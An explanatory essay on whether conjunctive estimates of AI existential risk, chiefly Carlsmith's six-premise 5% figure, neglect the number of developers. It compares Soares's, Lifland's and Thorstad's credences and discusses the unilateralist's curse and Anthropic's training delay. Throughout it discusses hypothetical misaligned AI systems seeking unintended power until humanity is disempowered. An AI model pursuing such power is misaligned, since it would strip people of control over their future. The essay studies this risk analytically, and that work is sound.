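# The "someone will build it anyway" argument against conjunctive estimates of AI risk

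## What is the argument, and which estimates is it aimed at?

An existential catastrophe is commonly defined as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one, and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them might be another. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a catastrophe, and several have tried to estimate how likely that is. They have no past cases to count, so they base their estimates on an account of how the catastrophe would unfold.

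A conjunctive estimate of the risk of an AI disaster lists the things that must all happen for the disaster to occur, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Almost every factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the list grows and can easily end up at a few per cent. Critics argue that such a figure understates the danger because many companies and states will be able to build dangerous systems, and a disaster needs only one developer reckless enough to deploy a system that a careful developer would hold back.

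The critics treat the catastrophe as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several events would bring it about. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the distinction affects the probability. A disaster that requires every condition on a list can be no more likely than the least likely condition, while a disaster that requires only one is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Both models are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

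### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Suppose a commuter takes a bus and then a train, and each is late on 20 of 100 mornings. If the delays were unrelated, we would expect both to be late on 4 of those mornings, because 20% of 20% is 4%. But snow delays both. If the train is late on 12 of the 20 mornings when the bus is late, then both are late on 12 mornings in 100, three times as many.

The number that the commuter needs is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that certain others have already happened. The chance of a late train given a late bus is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The usual notation is P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A", and the multiplication rule is:

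P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Here that gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. With a longer list, each factor is conditional on everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule is exact, and nobody in this dispute rejects it, but the factors are hard to estimate. Someone judging the chance that a train will be late, given that the bus is late, may still picture an ordinary morning and answer 20%.

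But snow lowers the chance that at least one of the two is late. That happens on 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 mornings, compared with 36 if the delays were unrelated. A common cause makes it more likely that everything on a list happens and less likely that at least one thing does. In the argument about AI, the difficulty of making a system safe can be such a common cause.

### Carlsmith's 5%

The standard example of a conjunctive estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand well enough what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

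He worries that such systems will be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that these aims will lead them to seek power. He broke this worry into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a credence, or personal degree of belief, assuming all the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
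| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
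| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the product most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that only had to behave safely in the conditions it would actually meet. He thought that testing would expose many problems, and that regulation, liability and fear for their own safety would put developers off systems they did not trust. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of disempowering everyone. People might still notice the misaligned systems and stop them before they gained lasting power.

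His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also described the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen without all six premises being true. For example, a developer might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity where no strong incentive existed. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

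In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note did not include new credences for the six premises. Critics usually attack his original 5% estimate, which he gave up after about a year. The revision does little to end the dispute, though, because the critics' own estimates are several times higher than 10%.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the critics' case against an estimate like this one runs as follows.

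1. Many developers (companies, states or other groups) will be able to build dangerous AI systems.
2. Unless the world first reaches a secured state, in which no developer can any longer cause the catastrophe, at least one of them will deploy a misaligned system.
3. One is enough.
4. The later premises in the estimate therefore deserve probabilities near 1, and a product of moderate numbers is too low.

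These steps come from two texts with different purposes. The claims about developers are clearest in Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who has written about this danger since the 2000s, published it on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. In the fourth item, he argues that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere" (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, he writes, "5 other actors will have the capability to destroy the world". Later, increasingly weak developers with a smaller share of the world's computing power will have it too. If all the powerful developers hold back together,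 that "just delays this time limit".

Yudkowsky completes the argument in neighbouring items of *AGI Ruin*. He says that building only a weak and harmless system does not solve the problem, because more developers will later be able to build a stronger one and "one of them will do so". He also says that a misaligned system above a certain level of ability kills everyone, so nobody gets a second attempt. The way out, in his view, is a "pivotal act", a very large task that a developer performs with an aligned AI (one that pursues the intended aims) to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. In the terms used above, its purpose is to reach a secured state. His stock example is burning all the GPUs in the world, which he says he does not advocate but uses to indicate roughly how much power the task would take.

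Yudkowsky asserts the two years and the five developers without deriving them, and they are best read as an indication of the pace he expects. His items answer people who hope that the world will abstain from AGI or settle for safe, weak systems. They are not directed at Carlsmith and do not discuss multiplying probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate has a 2070 deadline, so the claim that someone will do it by 2070 bears on his number, but the weaker claim that someone will eventually do it does not. Yudkowsky's intervals are short enough to meet that deadline unless the first dangerous system arrives very late in the period.

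Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, connected the argument to Carlsmith's figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith lay in the words "superficially attractive to deploy", because he did not think a system would need to look very good for someone to deploy it. In one of his examples, a team can see that its system is unsafe, but a state already has a copy of the code and is running it in a risky way, so the team decides that its own deployment is the lesser danger. On this view, even if alignment is not extraordinarily difficult, things go wrong if it takes longer than the interval between the first sufficiently capable AGI and "the time that someone else deploys one".

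In replies that appear alongside these comments, Carlsmith expected that interval to be more useful than Soares did, with researchers having years to work on systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also expected long delays between a system's development and its large-scale use, mostly because of bureaucracy, regulation and public fear of new technology, and only partly because developers would be careful.

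Carlsmith had also given a shorter version of his argument with three premises: that the systems become feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones go on to cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. Soares put the same three at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. Very little of the gap comes from their disagreement about when the systems become feasible. Using Soares's 85% for that premise raises Carlsmith's estimate only to 6%, and using Carlsmith's 65% still leaves Soares's at 59%.

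The number of developers is not the only reason for that gap. Soares also thought there was little room between an AI that does a trillion dollars of damage and one that kills everybody, and that society would waste any warning it received. Carlsmith said he gave more weight than Soares to favourable possibilities on many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how well people correct mistakes. Small doubts on each of these questions combine to make his total much lower.

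The six-premise version better shows how much the argument about developers could raise the estimate by itself. The argument bears most directly on premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 requires only that *some* deployed systems go badly wrong, which becomes more likely as more developers deploy them, and premise 5 depends on whether one such failure is enough. If both were certain and Carlsmith's other credences were unchanged, the product would be 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 20%. That is four times his original figure but still far below Soares's. To go much higher, a critic also has to raise the credence in premise 3, which depends heavily on how hard alignment is, whoever attempts it. The adjustment could also involve double counting, since Carlsmith discussed the number of developers and may already have allowed for it.

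Yudkowsky and Soares have since put the claim in a more sweeping form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write, in a sentence quoted by Lawfare, that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, they say they do not think any team could build one safely with modern methods. They call even the more cautious companies reckless, and complain that Anthropic, widely regarded as a leader on safety, has altered its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them.

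This changes why the number of developers matters. If no developer can build a safe superintelligence, having many developers is dangerous mainly because they are unlikely to all abstain, and differences in caution hardly matter once one of them builds it. If a careful developer could succeed, the danger comes from how much developers differ in caution. A reader who is fairly hopeful about alignment can reject the first form of the worry, which is the book's, and still accept the second.

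### The excuse with the same wording

People also defend building AI by saying "If we do not build it, others will". In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he started his own AI company. In June 2025 Musk said he had come to realise that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather take part than watch. Yudkowsky and Soares report that other researchers say China will otherwise get there first. They see some truth in this explanation of people's motives, but they give more weight to over-optimism and to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk.

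The excuse is much older than AI. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, an article on the website Butterflies and Wheels, gives an example from July 2002, when the British prime minister Tony Blair remarked that someone else would supply the arms if Britain didn't. The reasoning is that the bad result will happen anyway, so there is no point in criticising the person who contributes to it. According to the article, even moral theories that judge actions only by their consequences cannot justify this reasoning.

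The critics' argument and the excuse both rest on the premise that others will go ahead. The critics conclude that the total risk to the world is higher than a conjunctive estimate suggests. The excuse is about one developer's responsibility, and it also requires that this developer's entry make no difference, neither speeding up the others nor adding another chance of failure. The critics' argument does not support that further claim. The excuse may even help make the shared premise true, because Carlsmith lists the wish to stop someone else from deploying first among developers' motives for deploying.

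Some people accept that the race is real and conclude that developers should stop it together. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that "If we don't do it, somebody else will" is part of what drives the companies. He said they are wrong to believe that nobody can defuse the race, because governments could restrict the large stocks of chips and the energy it depends on. By July 2026, staff inside the companies were saying similar things. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". If such coordination can work, the claim that somebody will always go ahead is false, or at least depends on what governments and companies do.

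That is one of three factual disputes over the four steps. The others are how much risk each additional developer adds and whether a single failure would be beyond correction. The remaining dispute is about method. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a falsely low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. If Carlsmith's estimate rests on this fallacy, 5% would be too low even in a world with only one developer.

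## Do published estimates overlook the number of developers?

If a conjunctive estimate covers only one developer's system, the risk people care about is probably higher than its product. Carlsmith's report is still the obvious place to check for this mistake. Five years after Carlsmith first published the report's six premises, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) presents them as a leading formulation of the argument that AI will seek power and disempower humanity.

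### The wording of the premises

Premise 4 is that "some deployed" systems will seek power in unintended ways and collectively cause a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 5 is that some of this power-seeking will grow "in aggregate" until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Neither premise mentions a particular developer, so both would be true whether one company's system did everything or hundreds of systems from dozens of developers each did a part. The argument about developers can therefore only be a reason to change the probabilities assigned to the premises, not the premises themselves.

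Carlsmith chose this wording deliberately. Earlier writers on AI risk often imagined a single misaligned system taking over the world. He thought the danger was broader, because losing power would matter regardless of how many systems people lost it to. He points out that chimpanzees have very little say in the world, even though no single human or institution rules it. He also thought that a decision to deploy one system might add only a little risk, but that these risks could accumulate over time and across many developers. The misbehaviour of many uncoordinated systems could then add up to a catastrophe that no single deployment caused.

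That goes further than the critics' claim that one failure is enough, because it also covers a world where one failure would not be enough but thirty would. The number of developers matters even more in that world. However, many misaligned systems could hinder one another. Carlsmith notes that they would be competing for power with one another as well as with people, though they might also cooperate.

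### Developers in Carlsmith's own reasoning

The report's short section "Number of relevant actors" already contains much of the critics' case. Carlsmith writes that once some developers can build these systems, more and more will be able to unless somebody works to prevent it. Without a good deal of coordination, these developers will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. He concludes that "even if many actors are adequately cautious and responsible, some plausibly won't be". One developer might be too confident that its system is aligned. Another might care more about profit than about harm to society, or operate where no regulator or court can reach it.

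He suggests an analogy with the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value, and so often pays too much. Similarly, if twenty developers each judge whether a system is safe, the one that deploys it may well be the one that most overestimated its safety.

Carlsmith cautions that developers' systems may be safe or unsafe together, most obviously because alignment is equally easy or hard for everyone. If alignment is so easy that systems are safe by default, extra developers add little risk. They add more if safety takes some care and responsibility, because then a developer can fail to take enough.

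He also describes how the danger could grow with time. Developers that spend less on alignment can spend more on capabilities, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems. But he sees an opposite tendency too, since the more responsible developers may also have more money and talent. He warns against reading too much into such models. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but that has not led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and customers keep standards up.

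He returns to these considerations when explaining his 65% for premise 4, citing the "lot of relevant actors in the world", their very different levels of caution, and his pessimism about international coordination. He expects the less responsible developers to start using the systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow. The remaining 35% comes mainly from his hopes that early failures in weaker systems will provoke an adequate response, that the misaligned systems will have limited abilities, and that developers will try hard to avoid mistakes costing trillions of dollars.

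A critic who raises the probability of premise 4 because there are many developers, some of them reckless, is using a reason that Carlsmith already used. The critic can still say that Carlsmith gave it too little weight, but must then argue for how much it deserves.

Considering the number of developers can also lower an estimate. Carlsmith supports his pessimism with the example of climate change, which decades of warnings have not solved, partly because so many parties contribute to it. An anonymous reviewer of his report, a software engineer on an AI research team, found the comparison misleading because far more parties can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build these systems. The reviewer was also optimistic about early warnings, and gave premise 4 a probability of only 10%.

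The charge of oversight is stronger against premise 5. Carlsmith justifies his 40% in a few sentences that do not mention the number of developers. In his earlier chapter on correction, he lists the number of developers able to take such risks among the underlying causes of the problem, and says that an adequate response will probably have to address at least one of those causes. But a reader cannot tell how much this influenced the 40%. The number of developers should matter a good deal, because stopping one developer's misaligned system does not by itself stop another developer from deploying the next one.

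### Picturing one system or all of them

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, accepts that the breakdown is technically fine but thinks its format leads people to underestimate the risk. As they go through the premises, they tend to ask how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. Lifland thinks they should ask how likely the world is to reach a secured state, in which no developer will deploy such a system. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the later premises may be correct, but people avoid them because they sound overconfident.

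Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 leaves a 35% chance that the premise is false even though dangerous systems are feasible, in demand, and much easier to build than safe ones. For it to be false, all the world's developers must reach 2070 without their systems together doing a trillion dollars of damage through unintended power-seeking. The chance of this is not necessarily tiny, even if 35% sounds high, because it does not require each developer to make a separate wise decision. A treaty, or a method that made alignment easy, could keep many developers' systems safe at once.

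Carlsmith had tried something similar in an appendix to the report, where he restated each premise as the claim that the bad outcome won't happen. He gave these versions 35% for premise 4 and 60% for premise 5, the exact complements of his original figures. He doubted that this did much to protect him from bias, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The restatement also doesn't answer Lifland's point, because "no catastrophe by 2070" is different from a secured state, and someone who considers only the former may never ask what would restrain all the developers.

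Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions they would expect to win from, and he wanted people to think about good futures in the same way. In his reply to the review, Carlsmith objected that this would bring in too much outside the report's scope, such as the misuse of aligned AI, merely mediocre futures, and existential risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys a disempowering system is important, and that the report could have made clearer that such a state is necessary. Lifland answered that even if we care only about obvious catastrophes, we still need to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

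Little disagreement about presentation remains after that exchange. It is less clear how much the presentation distorts people's numbers, because Lifland offered his view of readers as a judgement and did not test it. As one example of an estimate made with the problem in mind, he gave the six premises credences of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, for a product of about 30%.

That is nearly six times Carlsmith's total, and somewhat more than half of the difference comes from premises 4 and 5, where the number of developers matters most directly. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for those two premises with Lifland's 90% and 80% gives a total of 14%, nearly three times the original. Lifland's higher credences in strong incentives and, above all, in the difficulty of alignment then roughly double it. Although he was thinking about every developer, Lifland still gave a 20% chance that humanity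 would keep some power after a trillion dollars of damage.

### Catastrophes that skip a premise

A conjunctive estimate can also be too low because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. Thomas Larsen, who works on AI safety, makes this objection in detail against premises 2 and 3. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI, whether or not all six premises hold, at 35% to 40%.

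On premise 2, Larsen finds it hard to imagine a world without incentives to build these systems, given how strongly status, money, power and scientific curiosity motivate people. He adds that even if society offered no incentives, somebody might deploy a system just because they wanted to. This becomes more likely as more people are able to do it.

On premise 3, he argues that things could go badly even if alignment isn't hard. If making a system safe takes even a little extra computing power, companies that do it could lose ground, year after year, to companies that don't. He also mentions that someone could use well-aligned AI to set up a dictatorship, and that humanity could permanently commit itself to values it would otherwise have outgrown.

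The dictatorship and the badly chosen values might well be existential catastrophes, but they are not the kind that Carlsmith was estimating. His figure is for catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and he explicitly leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people. These examples are reasons to expect a higher total risk from AI. They do not show that he got his own, narrower question wrong. (Lifland's 35% to 40% covers the broader category, so we can't read the whole gap between it and his 30% as missing routes to Carlsmith's catastrophe.)

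Larsen's examples of the enthusiast and the competing companies are more of a problem for the estimate. If the systems involved are misaligned, both are routes to the catastrophe Carlsmith had in mind that do not require all six premises to be true. Carlsmith had conceded that such routes exist by calling his figure a lower bound and suggesting adding a percentage point or two for them. That would put between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the risk outside the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith tells Soares that he does not think these routes account for anything close to half of the risk. He says that nearly all such scenarios include great damage, full disempowerment and a catastrophic result, and that the main ones also include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem.

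If he were wrong and they did account for half, his total would double to about 10%, still far below the critics' estimates. Those estimates require much higher credences in the premises themselves.

### How far can the argument move the total?

We can test how sensitive Carlsmith's total is by changing the credences in his list. The table gives the six credences in order, and each total is their product. We are not recommending any particular figure.

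| Version | Premises 1 to 6 (%) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5% |
| Premises 4 and 5 raised to 95% | 65, 80, 40, 95, 95, 95 | 18% |
| Premises 2, 4 and 5 certain | 65, 100, 40, 100, 100, 95 | 25% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain | 100, 100, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 10% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain, 4 and 5 at 95% | 100, 100, 40, 95, 95, 95 | 34% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% |
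| Soares | 85, 100, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 69% |

If the argument about developers persuades someone to raise premises 4 and 5 to 95%, their total goes from 5% to about 18%. Suppose they go further and treat both premises as certain. Suppose they also treat premise 2 as certain, because with so many developers somebody is bound to have a reason to build the systems. The total is still only about 25%.

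It stops there because premises 1 and 3 have not changed. Having more developers might mean the systems are built somewhat sooner, but it does not make alignment technically harder.

The number of developers could affect premise 3 in another way, because the premise is also about which systems look "superficially attractive to deploy", and that varies between developers. Soares objected to this part of the premise. Explaining his 40%, Carlsmith mentions that differences in caution could leave some developers willing to deploy a system that they know may be misaligned. If having many developers justified raising premise 3 to, say, 60%, the 18% in the table would become 27%. But the premise would still require safe systems to be much harder to build than dangerous ones. If a safe system is nearly as easy to build, even careless developers may end up with it.

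Some critics doubt premises 3 and 4 for reasons unrelated to the number of developers. Both premises usually rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but denies that this shows an AI would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system could also be misaligned without posing much danger, for example if it valued green tea slightly too much.

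If he is right, even a hundred reckless developers might deploy carelessly built systems without causing a catastrophe. In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and his six credences multiplied to about 0.00002%. Treating premises 4 and 5 as certain would raise that product several hundred times, but only to about 0.015%.

Thorstad's case is less decisive than those numbers. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish a strong enough form of instrumental convergence, which doesn't show that it is false. Some of his evidence is also thin. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. But a sensible answer in a conversation is weak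 evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

The recalculation uses credences from 2021, some of which are out of date. As of the end of 2026, developers sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete hard to build better ones. This suggests that premises 1 and 2 are close to settled. If we treat both as certain and leave the others unchanged, Carlsmith's total rises to about 10%, close to his revised 2022 estimate. Raising premises 4 and 5 to 95% as well brings it to 34%. The argument about developers still multiplies the total by three and a half, but it now adds 24 percentage points instead of 13.

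Premise 2 is the less settled of the two, because it is easy to mistake for a weaker claim. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build systems that combine advanced abilities, planning and an accurate understanding of what power would do for them. Some readers have taken it to be the chance that anybody would even try to build AI that acts as an agent. Most of his remaining 20% covered the possibility that this combination would not be very useful, because collections of specialised systems could do the same work. In that case, even a large number of fiercely competing developers could have no strong incentive to build the kind of system he was worried about, since the number of developers doesn't determine which design works best.

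Changing only premises 1 and 2 is also a problem, because Carlsmith's other credences were for systems that might arrive at any time up to 2070. On premise 3, he remarked that fifty years was a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time to prepare, and other developers will have decades to catch up before 2070. Both are reasons to raise the later credences. An early arrival also gives people more time to notice failures and respond to them, which is a reason to lower the credences, but 10% is probably still low for someone who otherwise shares Carlsmith's 2021 views.

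Much of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith is about premises other than 4 and 5. Besides the three credences behind his 77%, Soares gave quick ones in his comments for all six of Carlsmith's premises, rounded to the nearest 5%: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. They multiply to about 69%, and he expected his real estimate to be higher. The table's second row uses his 95% for each of premises 4 and 5, which raises Carlsmith's total from 5% to 18%. Keeping Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and using Soares's for the other four gives 20%. Either set of changes alone therefore makes Carlsmith's total between three and four times as high.

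So premises 4 and 5 account for a little under half of the gap, measured by how much they multiply the total, and the number of developers accounts for only part of that. Soares's 95% for premise 5 also reflects his view that few outcomes lie between a trillion dollars of damage and human extinction. Carlsmith was sympathetic to that point and had been thinking about raising his own probability for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed. That reason would apply even if only one developer could build the systems.

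## If some developers hold back, will another build it anyway?

Having many developers makes Carlsmith's premise 4 more likely only if some of them go ahead when others hold back. People usually express this as "someone will build it anyway", which could mean any of three things:

- Someone builds an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous.
- A reckless developer builds one.
- A reckless developer builds one before the world reaches a secured state.

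Someone will almost certainly build such a system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) assumes that a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, and he runs one of them, Anthropic. But nothing has to go wrong if the builder is careful and alignment is feasible. Even a reckless developer may do little harm if it builds the system late, say twenty years after governments begin inspecting every large stock of AI chips. The critics therefore need the stronger claim that a reckless developer will build such a system before a secured state exists.

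That claim is itself conjunctive. Suppose you are 95% sure that someone will build a dangerous system, 80% sure that a reckless developer will then build one too, and 60% sure that this would happen before a secured state is reached. The probability of the full claim is then about 46%. People can easily feel 95% sure of it because the familiar wording, "someone will build it anyway", covers only the first step.

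Whether holding back helps also depends on how a secured state would be reached. If it requires a careful developer to perform a pivotal act, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, that developer's restraint could delay the act and give a reckless rival time to catch up. If it requires a treaty, or researchers learning how to align AI, restraint gives people more time to achieve it. Amodei leans towards the first view, since he expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

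### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can be reckless because they are greedy, indifferent or under pressure. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can also act recklessly when every member wants only what is best for everyone. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, so the planet cools.

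To apply their model to AI, suppose that deploying a certain system would be a bad idea, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Each developer's estimate of that value is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the true value. Each developer deploys the system if its own estimate is above 0.

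A developer makes the wrong decision only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. It holds back with a probability of about 84%. For N developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself N times, so:

P(at least one deploys) = 1 − 0.84^N

| Developers | Chance that at least one deploys | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
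| 2 | 29% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | +0.03 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 |

The developers in the bottom row are no more careless than the one in the top row, and their average estimate is still −1. But deployment depends on the most optimistic developer, not the average, and the more developers there are, the more optimistic that developer tends to be. The table puts numbers on Carlsmith's auction analogy. If one developer deploys a system that all the others have held back, this is some evidence that the developer has underestimated the danger.

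Real developers differ from those in the model in two ways. They read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the project has the same value whoever undertakes it, whereas Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on how carefully its developer trains, tests and monitors it. If he is right, a careful company may be justified in deploying a system where a careless one would not be. But other companies, judging by their own systems, would then expect the careless company's system to be better than it is.

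Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The most obvious is for everyone to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow and may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anybody, by asking before it acts what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else has judged it to be worse. Sensible bidders at auctions make a similar correction when they bid less than their own estimates. If projects of this kind are good as often as they are bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates, a lone developer should act on any estimate above 0. Each of two developers should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1.

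The remaining remedy is for each member to comply with the group's decision, even when they disagree with it. The group might follow existing law or take a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genetic material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

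This works less well between countries. If every developer obeys its national law, the country with the most favourable view of the project is most likely to allow it, and the curse reappears with countries in place of developers. A treaty that needs every country's signature has the opposite problem, because the country that likes the treaty least can block it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that history does not show unilateral action to be mostly harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it may not. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. The objection is a reason to be wary of telling everyone to conform, but it doesn't make it less likely that someone will build the technology anyway, because people who are usually right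 to act alone will still sometimes go ahead with a harmful project.

### When one developer holds back

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

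*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year could therefore expect several others to pass the point where it had stopped.

Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, now works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the project's estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

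Lifland notes when he gives the figure that Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Some of the six weeks may therefore disappear because Anthropic's own researchers keep working, rather than because rivals catch up. The figure also comes from a model, not from observations of rivals. It is weak evidence about what would happen if Anthropic stopped altogether, though it is good evidence that a short, partial delay by one company achieves little.

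A modest rule could achieve more if developers applied it repeatedly. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

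RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. If the company thinks things are 80% likely to go well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% likely if a rival does, stopping would seem to lower the chance of a good outcome.

Whether the company should stop depends on the probability, q, that its rival will go ahead. Suppose that things go well if nobody builds the system. If the company stops, the chance of a good outcome is then 1 − 0.4q. When q is below one half, this is higher than the 80% chance if the company carries on. On these numbers, a company that puts q at 90% should carry on and one that puts it at 30% should stop, even if they agree about the dangers of AI.

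### When everyone has to hold back

The record of other dangerous or tempting technologies is mixed. In gain-of-function research, scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them. In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. Leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, extended it to about a year, and then resumed the work. From October 2014 to December 2017 the US government withheld new funding from some gain-of-function experiments, but this did not bind laboratories with other funding. Neither pause lasted, which gives some support to the "someone will build it anyway" argument. But the voluntary pause stopped the main laboratories together for about a year, which is more than one laboratory could have achieved by stopping alone.

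Climate change, Carlsmith's own example, is a longer-running failure. The European Union emits about a third less greenhouse gas than in 1990, while the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half. This shows how hard it is to get every country to give up something profitable. It is weaker evidence about a single reckless developer, because no country's emissions decide the outcome alone and each country's cuts help a little whatever the others do.

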